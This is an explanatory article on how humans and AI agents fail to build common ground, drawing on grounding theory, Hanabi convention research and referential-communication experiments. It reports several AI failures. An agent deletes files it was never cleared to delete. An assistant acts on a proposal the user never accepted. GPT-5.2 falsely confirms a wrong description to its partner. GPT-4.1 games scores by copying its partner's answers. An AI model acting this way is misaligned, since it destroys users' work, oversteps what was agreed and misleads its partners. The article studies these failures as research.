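# Lack of common ground between humans and AI agents

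## What common ground is and how communication fails without it

Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the participants in a conversation share and believe they share. People rely on it whenever they leave something unsaid. Suppose a user tells an AI agent (a program that uses software tools to carry out tasks), "Delete old documents to free up space". The user assumes the agent will keep files that belong to ongoing projects or have no backup, so doesn't mention them. If the agent simply deletes the largest old files, it has followed the literal instruction but may have destroyed work that nobody can replace.

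The example comes from *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026), which tested 16 models on 205 simulated tasks built around requirements that a user would expect but not state. An agent could discover each requirement by investigating before acting, for instance by checking whether a backup existed. The best model met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. *Implicit Intelligence* included only tasks that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, so the figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary requests go wrong, but it does show that capable models can miss requirements they could have discovered.

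### How people establish that they understand each other

The standard account of how people avoid such failures is the theory of grounding, which the psychologist Herbert Clark developed with several colleagues. Grounding is the process by which partners jointly establish that they have understood something well enough. (AI researchers also use the word to mean linking words to the world or tying answers to source documents.) Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, define common ground as mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions, and treat grounding as the way people keep it up to date while they talk.

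In one of their recorded exchanges, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car, stumbling over the last word. Barbara has understood most of the sentence but is unsure of its end, so she asks "have a car?" She answers no only after Alan says "yeah". Clark and Brennan hold that Alan had only presented his question when he first uttered it, whereas the usual view is that he had already asked it. A contribution to a conversation has a presentation phase, in which one partner puts an utterance forward for the other to consider, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood. Until that evidence arrives, the speaker cannot tell whether the listener missed the utterance, noticed it without hearing it properly, heard the words, or understood what they meant.

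A listener's silence about problems is weak evidence of understanding, and people ordinarily look for positive evidence. The most obvious kind is an acknowledgement, such as "uh huh" or a nod. Another is a relevant next turn, since an answer that fits the question shows that the listener understood it. The most basic is continued attention, which a speaker can judge from the listener's gaze. If every acknowledgement needed its own acknowledgement, no conversation could end. A relevant next turn prevents this because it accepts the last contribution and starts the next one at the same time.

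How much evidence of understanding partners need depends on what they are doing. Clark and Brennan call this threshold the grounding criterion. Partners meet it when they believe they have understood each other "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back more than 70% of the time, but few people would do the same with gossip. Two partners can set different thresholds. For example, a father teaching a five-year-old to work a machine may keep testing the child's understanding long after the child is satisfied. The agent in the opening example applied a lax criterion to deleting files, which calls for a strict one.

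Clark and Brennan also explain why people say so little. According to the principle of least collaborative effort, partners try to minimise their combined work, from the start of a contribution to its acceptance. Someone describing an odd figure may say "the person ice skating that has two arms?" with a rising tone, and leave the partner to confirm the description or offer a better one. A short request to an agent is sensible for the same reason, but only if the agent asks for the details it needs. Saying a few words and answering one question takes the user less work than listing every exception in advance.

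A clarifying question resolves doubt about what someone meant, while a repair corrects a misunderstanding after it has occurred. People prefer to correct their own utterances before anyone prompts them, because a correction by the other party usually takes extra turns. They also try to make repairs quickly, because a failure to understand one utterance tends to make the next one harder to understand.

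Text chat removes many of the means people use to establish common ground. Face-to-face partners share their surroundings, see and hear each other, and can give and receive signals at the same moment. Typed conversation between terminals, the closest equivalent to a chat window in 1991, had none of these properties. Gaze, nods, puzzled looks and rising intonation are lost, and it is hard to time a typed "okay" so that it confirms one particular point without interrupting. Chat does leave a record that both sides can reread. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) points out that writers can also revise a message before sending it. Careful wording can prevent some misunderstandings. The main evidence of understanding that remains is a relevant next turn. An agent's next turn may be an action, such as deleting files, in which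 case the user learns how the agent interpreted the request only after the action is done.

### What lets one party presume that the other knows

Speakers can't establish all their common ground from scratch, so they assume much of it. *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (Clark and Marshall, 1981) identifies three bases for these assumptions: membership in the same community, shared perception of the surroundings, and earlier conversation. An AI agent has each of these only in part.

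Two people who learn that they are both pediatricians can immediately presume a body of practice that each knows and expects the other to know. The entry on common ground in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) argues that chatbots belong to no such community except the speakers of a language, so a nuclear physicist talking to one will wonder whether it is safe to mention leptons. Current models can discuss leptons well, but their fluency in physics doesn't show which of a particular laboratory's habits they will follow. The physicist has a better guide with a human colleague, whose job is enough to infer roughly what that person knows, doesn't know and regards as normal practice.

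Shared perception is also patchy, because the agent receives only the files, screens or images that the software passes to it, and the user often cannot see which ones those are. The user and the agent may both see the same folder without either having good reason to assume that the other sees it.

Earlier conversation is the best of the three within a single session because both parties can refer to the same transcript. Across sessions, its usefulness depends on what a memory system stored and in what form.

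### Conventions, pacts and the cost of a shared code

Some common ground is shared by a whole population and some by only two people. A convention, as the philosopher David Lewis defined it in 1969, is a regularity that a population follows because its members expect each other to, even though others would have served as well. English speakers say "dog" and French speakers say "chien", but either word would work in both languages. A conceptual pact, a term from Susan Brennan and Clark's 1996 work, is a temporary agreement between two particular partners on how to describe something. Pairs who repeatedly describe unfamiliar figures to each other need fewer and fewer words, and Poelitz and colleagues note that a pair tends to keep using a description once they have settled on it, even when a more efficient one is available. A model can learn conventions from text that other people wrote, but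 it can't learn a pact that way because the pact exists only in the history of the two partners who made it.

Lewis also devised a game that shows what happens when a convention is missing. In the version described in *Learning Compositional Negation in Populations of Roth-Erev and Neural Agents* (2020), a sender sees which of several possible states is the actual one and chooses a symbol. A receiver sees only the symbol and tries to choose the action that fits the state. The symbols have no prior meaning, so any code that gives each state its own symbol works perfectly if both players use it.

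With *n* states and *n* signals there are *n*! such codes, or 120 when *n* is 5. Suppose the sender and receiver have each picked one at random. Whatever state the sender wants to convey, the signal for it is equally likely to stand for any of the *n* states in the receiver's code, so the receiver is right with probability 1/*n*. For five states that is 20%, the same as if the receiver ignored the signals and guessed. For any code the sender holds, only one of the receiver's 120 possible codes matches it completely, and 44 don't match it for any state. Inspecting either player alone would reveal nothing wrong, because each would do perfectly with a partner who used the same code.

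Practising together solves the problem, since even simple learning rules lead a pair towards a shared code over time. Each additional agent makes this harder, because a code that suits the current partner may differ from the one everyone else is converging on. Research on emergent communication, in which machines develop their own signals, and on the card game Hanabi addresses the same difficulty. A person and a language model start from English or another human language rather than from random codes, so the arithmetic applies only to what that language leaves open, such as how old a document must be to count as "old".

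*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) is a research agenda for building machines that help people and other machines cooperate. It puts common ground first among the components of communication, because a recipient who has no idea what the terms in a message refer to cannot understand the message or use it to decide what to do.

They also treat common ground as an investment. If building a code takes effort *F* and each message then takes effort *v*, *m* messages take *F* + *mv* in total. A more elaborate code, with a larger *F*, is worth building only if it saves enough effort on later messages. Scuba divers agree on a small set of hand signs with precise meanings, which is all they need under water. American Sign Language takes far longer to learn and has the ambiguity and open-endedness of speech, which suits it to a much wider range of cooperation.

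Dafoe and colleagues call establishing common ground between humans and machines "perhaps the greatest challenge", because the methods that work for other pairings don't carry over. Machines can talk to each other through fixed protocols or through learned codes that no human needs to read. Humans who lack a common language can use translation software, which maps one established language onto another. But fixed protocols are too narrow for what people want to say to machines, and the codes that machines develop among themselves typically lack basic features of human language, such as building the meaning of a phrase from the meanings of its parts. Dafoe and colleagues were writing when a useful chatbot was still a research goal. Developers have since established much of the common ground that can be built once for all users, by training models on enormous amounts of human text. Each new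 pair of user and agent still has to work out the rest between themselves.

### How a gap goes unnoticed

Missing common ground does more harm when people don't notice it, and they often don't. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) describes how this happens in a pattern it calls the "Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown". Party A believes that party B knows something. B doesn't know it, and doesn't know that he is supposed to, so he never asks. A takes the lack of a question as confirmation and interprets whatever B does next as if B had the knowledge. Their understandings of the situation diverge further until something happens that makes no sense to one of them.

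Klein and colleagues describe a speaker who asked an assistant to send a colleague the "presentation" he had given in Scotland, so that the colleague could repeat it in Vienna. The speaker meant everything he had used, but the assistant took the word to mean the slides and left out the handouts for an exercise. The colleague confirmed that he had received the file, and the speaker discovered the omission only by chance, the day before the colleague was due to fly. Klein and colleagues doubt that requiring the assistant to report back would have helped, because she would have mentioned the handouts only if she had already been unsure about them. They think the speaker could best have prevented the mix-up by explaining what he wanted to happen in Vienna. This suggests that clarifying questions alone won't prevent failures like this, because people ask them only when they notice a doubt.

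They apply the same analysis to machines. In a simulator study, pilots entered altitude limits for an approach into the flight software and then had to enter a runway change. The limits still applied, but the software deleted them, and the only sign was that two indications vanished from the display. A human copilot would have kept to the limits. Of 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed the deletion, and 12 of the 14 who did could not recover before the aircraft broke the limits.

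These cases show three kinds of failure, which call for different evidence. In the first, the parties have no shared convention to begin with, like the two players with randomly chosen codes. In the second, they fail to ground what they say during the exchange. The user and the agent both speak English, and the agent could have asked or checked, but it did neither and the documents were lost. In the third, the parties lose what they had established, as with the altitude limits.

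An assistant can remember a proposal but lose the fact that nobody accepted it. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that proposes to decline future sales pitches without consulting the user. The user moves on without replying, but the assistant's memory holds the proposal as a standing preference. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant turns it down. The result is false common ground, in which one party treats something as agreed when the other never accepted it.

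### Whether a language model can share anything at all

All of these terms assume that each party has beliefs about the other, and some critics deny that a language model can have such beliefs. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that common ground consists of facts, including facts about what the other person thinks, whereas a language model has only patterns of words. Its output looks as if it rested on common ground because those patterns come from conversations between people who did have it, and because people instinctively attribute a mind to anything that can hold a conversation. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) reports a related criticism, that generated text is not based on communicative intent or a model of the reader's state of mind. If this is right, a model cannot lose common ground with a user because it never had any.

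The strict definition causes problems for people too. On one reading, a proposition is common ground for two people only if each has the information, each has the information that both have it, and so on without end. The first four steps alone contain 30 propositions for two people and more than 11,000 for a group of ten, according to the OECS entry, and nobody checks them. Lewis proposed a finite alternative, in which the parties share a basis, such as a spoken agreement, that indicates to each both the proposition and that the other is aware of the basis. *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue by Default Rules of Inference* (1996) builds on that idea and adds that people have no access to each other's mental states either, so they infer what is mutual from outward behaviour and drop the inference when the behaviour is evidence against it.

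Researchers can take the same approach with machines. Poelitz and colleagues accept that mutual belief may be the wrong goal for people and language models. They treat successful coordination of actions as the evidence of grounding, because a model can appear to agree just by repeating its partner's words. According to the OECS entry, people treat an artificial agent as an unusual kind of partner and try to build common ground with it on those terms, so they still make assumptions whether or not the machine believes anything.

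Success at a task is an imperfect measure of common ground. The artificial agents in *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) learned to coordinate while interpreting the same signals differently. People can do something similar. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) cites work in which partners whose maps showed different numbers of the same landmark appeared to agree on which one they meant but understood it differently. A behavioural test therefore has to include situations in which a hidden difference in understanding would lead to a different action. Chen and colleagues do this by pairing two conversation histories that contain the same proposal and lead up to the same later event, and differ only in whether the user accepted the proposal or ignored it. An agent scores on a pair only if it acts when the proposal was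 accepted and asks when it was ignored, so an agent that always acts or always asks scores nothing. The rate of false common ground is the share of ignored proposals that the agent carries out anyway.

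## Cooperative games and the conventions that people and machines do not share

Cooperative games let researchers measure misunderstanding, because all the players share one score and nobody gains by misleading a partner. If two capable players do well with familiar partners but badly with each other, they are probably interpreting the same actions differently. Misunderstanding is harder to detect when players' interests conflict. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), for example, 234 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with either a GPT-5.2 chatbot or another person. A player in that game can understand their partner perfectly and still choose to betray them.

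In research on emergent communication, agents train together, receive rewards for completing tasks, and gradually settle on codes that work. These codes typically lack basic features of human language. Agents also develop private codes in games that people play, using ordinary moves as signals.

### Hanabi and private conventions

In the card game Hanabi, two to five players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or uses a token to give a hint, naming a colour or a rank and pointing to every matching card in a partner's hand. Discarding recovers a token. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses a life, and the third such mistake ends the game. A perfect score is 25, one point for each card on the stacks.

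Hint tokens are scarce, so players can't learn everything about their cards from the literal content of hints. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) explains that successful players convey extra information through their choice of action. If the next red card to be played is the 2 and a partner points to a single red card in a player's hand, that player may infer that it is the red 2, although the hint gave only its colour.

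Agents usually learn Hanabi through self-play, training with copies of themselves. They become extremely good with those copies, and *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) reports an average of 24.65 points in two-player games. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) tested how agents play with different partners. They used one self-play method to train 12 agents that differed only in their random starting points and some details of their networks. The agents averaged 23.97 points with themselves and 2.52 with each other. In one pair, an agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

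Researchers distinguish two settings for cooperation with new partners. In ad hoc teamwork, which Peter Stone and colleagues described in 2010, an agent joins unfamiliar teammates without a strategy agreed in advance. The teammates may have learned in any way, and the agent typically tries to learn about them as they play. Zero-shot coordination, which Hu and colleagues set out, is narrower. Designers may agree on a training method, but they train their agents separately, and the agents get no practice together and no time to adapt. People haven't followed such a method, so an agent that handles zero-shot coordination well may still fail with them.

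### Two ways to avoid arbitrary conventions

Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, removes conventions that depend on arbitrary labels. In their example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play leads an agent to one of the nine because they are worth the most, but a separately trained agent will probably have settled on a different one. Strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They do far better by choosing the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one both can single out without prior agreement.

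Let *J*(*A*, *B*) be the expected score when one player follows strategy *A* and the other follows *B*. Self-play maximises *J*(*A*, *B*) over pairs of strategies. Other-Play maximises the average of *J*(*A*, *φ*(*B*)), where *φ* is a random relabelling that leaves the rules of the game unchanged. In Hanabi, the relabellings swap the colours. Each agent sees the colours shuffled differently in every training game, so a rule such as "blue means discard your first card" stops working, because the partner may see a blue hint as red.

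Adding Other-Play raised the average score between separately trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32. The average reached 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict which of their cards they could play. Some private conventions survived because they didn't depend on any particular colour, such as one agent's use of a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The averages include the points teams had when they lost their last life, though the standard rules score such games as zero. The self-play agent had averaged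 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so its score with those agents was a poor guide to its score with people. The test was small, and an earlier hand-written agent had also averaged about 15 points with human partners.

Off-belief learning, which Hu and other colleagues introduced in 2021, changes how an agent interprets its partner's past actions. During training, the agent estimates its hidden cards as if a fixed reference strategy had chosen every earlier action. At level 1, the reference strategy acts at random. A random player does not favor one hint over another, so a hint that a card is red conveys little more than the card's color. Each higher level interprets past actions as those of a player one level below, so higher levels can add conventions.

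Separately trained agents tend to be compatible because every training run starts from the same reference. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) paired five separately trained level-1 agents with each other, and the pairs averaged 20.90 points.

### From machine partners to human ones

Similar problems occur in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points by delivering dishes. Carroll and colleagues showed in 2019 that self-play agents fail with human partners in this game. Players can misunderstand each other even without a spoken code. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared how separately trained agents move when they are holding an onion and standing below a pot. Some preferred to move left and others up to the pot. Zhang and colleagues then trained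 an agent with many such partners in many different kitchens. In a test with 73 people, teams scored higher with this agent than with any of five earlier ones, although it had never trained in the test kitchens.

A team can score well in Overcooked despite coordinating poorly. In an experiment from *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), the agent could do most of the work alone, so the team's score stayed roughly constant even as people learned to deliver a larger share of the dishes. Hanabi is a better test of shared conventions because each player depends on the other for information.

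People may also dislike a partner that scores well. Ho Chit Siu and colleagues reported in 2021 that people preferred a rule-based Hanabi agent to a learned one despite similar scores. In a later experiment with 241 people, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) found that a team's final score predicted people's preferences less well than other measures. Missing conventions are one possible reason, and obvious mistakes are another. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) cites evidence that people rate agents lower when they make plainly bad moves, such as throwing away playable cards.

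Experiments with people are expensive and hard to repeat, so *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark, AH2AC2, that replaces the human players with programs called human proxies. The proxies learn to imitate players from hanab.live, a public Hanabi site, and then improve through self-play while a penalty keeps them close to the human style. The two-player proxies learned from 101,096 games. Each agent entered in the benchmark plays 1,000 games with proxies that stay on the organisers' server, so developers can't train against them.

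On the leaderboard published in June 2025, the two-player proxies averaged 22.76 points with each other. The best agent, trained with level-4 off-belief learning, averaged 21.04 with the proxies. It used no human data but beat every method that learned from the 1,858 two-player human games released with the benchmark. The best of those methods scored 19.41. Other-Play scored 13.91 and ordinary self-play 10.16. The language model DeepSeek-R1 scored 5.43, or 9.91 when its instructions described the conventions that hanab.live players use. Even then, more than half of its games ended in a score of zero. The model played only 100 games and dates from early 2025, so its result is a weak guide to what current models can do.

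### The convention gap

A low score with a new partner shows that something went wrong, but not which actions the partners interpreted differently. Fukushima and colleagues therefore examined individual plays. They asked how often the cards that players chose would have failed if hints meant only what they literally state, and compared this with how often the cards did fail:

convention gap = mean literal failure probability − observed failure rate

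The literal failure probability of a card is the probability that it won't fit on the stacks, given only the hints and the cards the player can see. Suppose hints have narrowed a card to red or blue and to a rank from 2 to 5, and the player has no hints about the rest of the hand. The red stack is at 1 and the blue stack is at 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 will fit. Excluding the copies already in view leaves eight equally likely cards: one each of red 2, red 3, red 4, red 5, blue 2 and blue 5, and two copies of blue 4. Three of the eight fit, so the literal failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players in such positions failed only 10% of the time, the gap between the literal failure probability and the actual failure rate would be 52.5 percentage points.

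Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what the game has revealed, and the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content. If the first two conditions hold but the gap does not approach zero, the partner's choices must have conveyed something more. A simulation that met all three conditions gave a gap of −0.01 points over about two million plays.

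They applied the measure to 425 games between people, 2,035 games between people and AI agents, and 4,900 simulated games between rule-based agents. In the mixed games, each person played with one of three agents, named Full, Intentional and Outer. Full and Intentional choose hints by considering what the person is likely to do next, and Full also treats the hints it receives as signals to play or discard. Outer chooses hints that give the person information they don't yet have.

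| Whose plays | Mean literal failure probability | Observed failure rate | Convention gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners, all games | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| People with Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| People with Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| People with Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |
| AI agents with AI agents | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

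People playing together took risks that usually succeeded. On the same turns, the card that was safest on a literal reading would have failed 15.6% of the time, three times as often as the card they played, so they weren't simply choosing by that reading. The AI pairs mostly avoided risk, and nearly 82% of their plays were certain to succeed. Such plays add nothing to the gap, whatever the partner meant, so the AI pairs' result doesn't show that machines can't develop conventions. Agents from the fifth level of off-belief learning had a gap of +21.7 points when they played with copies of themselves.

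People took similar literal risks with all three AI partners but failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full, even though Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the whole hand. When a person played a card straight after a hint, the play failed 30.8% of the time with Outer, against 7.6% with Full and 8.3% with Intentional. This is likely because people took a hint as advice to play the card, but Outer's hints often didn't have that purpose. All 22 people who had played at least three games with both Full and Outer showed a larger gap between literal risk and failure rate with Full, so the result can't be explained by different people playing with each agent.

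A positive gap doesn't prove that two players share a convention. In one simulation, a player that always played the newest card its partner had just pointed to reached +15.5 points because the partner tended to hint at playable cards. In 2019 work on emergent communication, Ryan Lowe and colleagues distinguished positive signalling, where messages depend on what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does. The gap is evidence only of positive signalling.

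The comparison between human pairs and mixed pairs also has weaknesses. The mixed games date from 2017 and used hand-written agents, and two of the 228 participants made 53% of the human plays. Weighting all participants equally lowers the gap from 16.4 to 14.6 points. The human pairs came from hanab.live, whose community publishes and teaches a system of conventions, so the gap would probably be smaller with casual players. The comparison between Full and Outer is more reliable because the same people played with both on the same site.

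### A human convention that the agents don't learn

A follow-up, *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, October 2026), compared human play with five levels of off-belief learning. The level-5 agent averaged 24.16 points when playing with a copy of itself, compared with 18.52 for the human games, but people had the larger convention gap.

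About three-quarters of the agent's gap came from one rule, playing a card immediately after the partner hinted its colour. On a literal reading of the hints, 41.1% of those plays should have failed, but only 0.8% did. People had almost the same gap in that situation.

People also use a hint about one card to tell a partner to play another, a technique that the hanab.live community teaches as the "finesse". Fukushima and Puphal found 193 cases in which someone played a card that no hint had pointed to, immediately after a colour hint about a different card. Based on the literal content of the hints, these plays had an average 69.6% chance of failing, but only 5.7% failed. The gap was 63.9 points for people and 6.1 for level 5, which rarely made such plays, and no other level came close to the human result.

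Fukushima and Puphal suggest that the training method may be responsible. Each level interprets a hint as if a fixed, lower-level strategy had given it. If that strategy never hints at one card to mean another, the next level has no reason to interpret a hint that way. The level-5 agent would probably ignore a person's finesse, even though the agent is the stronger player. Programs trained to imitate human games also kept the common conventions but lost the distinctively human ones. AH2AC2 relies on proxies trained partly by imitation, so a high score may not show that an agent can follow a finesse.

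### Language models as partners

Language models are trained on text about human conventions, but they don't necessarily rely on those conventions in play. Fukushima and colleagues paired several models with a new version of Full. GPT-5.4 played 158 cards over 50 shortened games, and 96% of them were certain to fit on a literal reading of the hints. Because it played so cautiously, we can't tell how it would interpret a hint that called for a risk. Full did take risks after GPT-5.4's hints and had a gap of +24.7 points, so GPT-5.4's choice of hints conveyed more than their literal content. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), the best of an older group of models, including o3, played with copies of themselves and scored about as well as the lower quartile of human players.

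Neither experiment involved people. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 copies and mixed pairs played a game in which one partner describes an ambiguous figure made of simple shapes and the other picks it out from a grid of ten. They played 50 turns, swapping roles each time. Accuracy rose from 81% to 93% in human pairs and from 56% to 99% in GPT-5 pairs. Mixed pairs began at 54% and reached only about 70%.

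Human pairs mostly described the figures by what they resembled, such as an ice skater, and soon needed only a few words. GPT-5 tended to give long geometric descriptions and often did not adopt the short names that people offered. When Jones and colleagues instructed it to use brief comparisons as people do, its messages became as short as human ones and accuracy improved slightly, but mixed pairs still did worse than human pairs.

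## Controlled experiments on whether language models build common ground

The game in which GPT-5 and people failed to settle on names for figures is based on an experiment that Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs published in 1986. One partner, the director, has a set of figures in a particular order and describes them one at a time. The other, the matcher, has the same figures in a different order and rearranges them to match. The pair repeats the task several times, with the figures in a new order each time. Because the figures have no ordinary names, partners must work out their own descriptions, and the later rounds show whether they can build on what they agreed earlier.

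People reliably shorten their descriptions over repeated rounds while accuracy holds steady or rises. In the human pairs that Jones and colleagues tested, the average description fell from 20 words to 6 while accuracy rose. If a matcher can find the right figure from a few words that would have meant nothing in the first round, the pair must be drawing on its history. Shorter descriptions alone would prove little, since a bored director might also say less.

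### Two experiments that disagree

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the task with pictures of baskets. (LVLMs, or large vision-language models, take images as well as text.) In each of four rounds, the director described 12 baskets and the matcher tried to pick them out from a set of 18. The two could exchange as many messages as they liked. The 89 pairs covered all four combinations of people and GPT-5.2 in the two roles.

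| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Change in accuracy per round (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | +4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | −5.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | −15.3 |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | −1.1 (not significant) |

Human pairs started at about 80% and ended above 90%. One pair came to call a basket the "scary rodent". Pairs of GPT-5.2 copies fell from 92% to 77%. They used about three times as many words as people in the first round, and they used no fewer in the last round than in the first.

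Accuracy fell fastest when GPT-5.2 directed a person, partly because the model sometimes described baskets in the wrong order after the first round. When one matcher objected that a basket "was already placed", GPT-5.2 replied that this was correct, although it had described the wrong basket. It also kept adding new details to descriptions that had already worked. Some matchers asked clarifying questions at first and then gave up. When a person directed GPT-5.2, accuracy was low from the start, and these pairs exchanged more words and messages than any others.

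Mixed pairs also did badly in the study by Jones and colleagues. The two experiments had conflicting results for pairs of AI copies, which improved in the Jones study until they were almost always right. Several differences in design could explain the conflict.

| | Zeng and colleagues | Jones and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.2 with reasoning off | GPT-5 with low reasoning |
| Objects | Baskets | Abstract figures |
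| Roles | Fixed | Swapped every turn |
| Messages | Free dialogue | One description, then a choice |
| Feedback | After each round of 12 | After every choice |
| Images from earlier rounds | Removed from the model's input | Kept in the model's input |

Reasoning probably affects accuracy. In follow-up runs with GPT-5.2's reasoning on, Zeng and colleagues recorded final-round accuracy of 92% at low and medium effort and 100% at high effort. Accuracy didn't collapse in these runs, but it didn't rise steadily either, so they saw no sign of common ground. Each setting had at most two sessions, so any explanation based on these runs is tentative.

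The missing images may matter more, because a model has no record of a picture that has left its input, while a person still remembers last round's baskets after they are out of sight. *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026), a later joint study by members of both teams, kept the earlier images in the input. The study ran 40 sessions between copies of GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5, using baskets and fixed roles. The director received either a prompt to be concise but informative or a prompt requiring descriptions of one or two words in later rounds.

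Accuracy was high under both prompts, but GPT-5.5 pairs averaged 710 words a round under the first and about a quarter of that under the second. By the fifth round under the second prompt, the director used a total of about 33 descriptive words for all 12 baskets, and the pairs were 97.5% accurate.

The joint study concludes that prompting explains why the earlier results diverged. Prompting accounts for the length of the descriptions, but not for the accuracy of the AI pairs. The pairs in the study by Jones and colleagues reached 99% accuracy without being told to be brief, while their descriptions barely shortened, from 58 words to 56. Restoring the images explains the accuracy better, but the joint study also changed how the matcher saw its own progress, so it can't isolate the cause. Together, the experiments suggest that copies of a model can use their history to choose more accurately,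 but don't use it to shorten their descriptions unless told to. GPT-5.5 is the newest model in any of these games, and OpenAI has since released a successor.

The joint study included no people, so it doesn't explain why mixed pairs failed. Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to write as briefly as people do, and 59% of its partners then took it for a person. Mixed pairs still lagged, so long-windedness isn't the whole reason. Jones and colleagues suggest that copies of a model interpret pictures alike but differently from people.

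If so, different models should also struggle with each other, as separately trained Hanabi agents do. Zeng and colleagues tested a few mixed pairs in their original study. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro ended at 50% accuracy whichever one directed, and pairs that included Claude Opus 4.5 ended at 8% or 63%, depending on the roles. Each result again comes from one or two sessions.

### Success and shared words as evidence

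Two partners may succeed, and use the same words, without relying on anything they established together. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by comparing 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies playing a figure-matching game with recordings of 42 human pairs. The study also built artificial pairs by combining turns from players in two different pairs, taken from points where both pairs were discussing the same figure at a similar stage. Both players in an artificial pair had experience of the figure but had never talked to each other, so words that a real pair shared because of its own history should be much rarer in the artificial pairs.

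Human partners shared wording more often when they had actually interacted. About one turn in five in the real human pairs contained shared wording, and the odds of this were nearly seven times as high as in the artificial pairs. For GPT-5, 97.9% of turns in real pairs and 98.2% in artificial pairs contained shared wording, so two copies used the same words whether or not they had interacted. They also succeeded in 95% of rounds, though their descriptions stayed almost as long as at the start. Neither their success nor their shared vocabulary is therefore good evidence of a conceptual pact.

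The test is weaker evidence that the copies had no pacts at all. GPT-5's turns averaged about 59 words, against 7 for people, so almost any turn would contain something shared, which made a difference hard to detect. Each session also ended as soon as a model gave away the target's label, so each figure came up fewer than two times on average. The rise from 56% to 99% in the experiment by Jones and colleagues is better evidence that copies learn from earlier rounds, since descriptions that any copy would understand should have worked from the beginning.

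Models sometimes succeed by taking shortcuts. *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (Imai, İnan and colleagues, 2025) reports on 150 games in which copies of older models had to work out which pictures they both held. GPT-4.1 often raised its score by copying its partner's answers, which works whenever the two players happen to have the same correct answers.

### Doubts that a model does not notice

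Poelitz and colleagues used a puzzle to study how partners catch their mistakes. A helper sees a target pattern of four pieces and instructs a worker, who must find them among 24 similar ones. Forty people each solved four puzzles in a row with GPT-4.1, some as helper and some as worker. Pairs reproduced the pattern exactly more often when the helper could see the worker's board. Pairs didn't improve over the four puzzles with or without this view, even though the puzzles reused the same pieces.

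In earlier studies, human pairs who couldn't see each other's work compensated by checking more, but the pairs with GPT-4.1 checked less. One reason may be that checking often achieved nothing. When a worker asked "is that right?", GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the worker's progress and gave the next instruction. In another session, a helper told GPT-4.1 to rotate a piece, then had to repeat the correction in the next puzzle. People adapted more than the model did, for instance by adopting its ID numbers for the pieces.

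*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) also tested newer models on the recorded instructions, because GPT-4.1 was already old. GPT-4.1 responded to 3.5% of instructions with a clarifying question, GPT-5 to 16.7% and GPT-5.5 to 6.2%. Some kinds of ambiguity did affect the models' responses. When the researchers made the instructions vaguer, all three models reported more uncertainty and more often held off placing a piece.

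By contrast, adding look-alike pieces to the board raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely changed the uncertainty that the models reported. A model tended to shift its confidence from the right piece to a similar one instead of dividing it between the two. This left it without the doubt that could have prompted a question, as with the assistant who sent the slides without the handouts.

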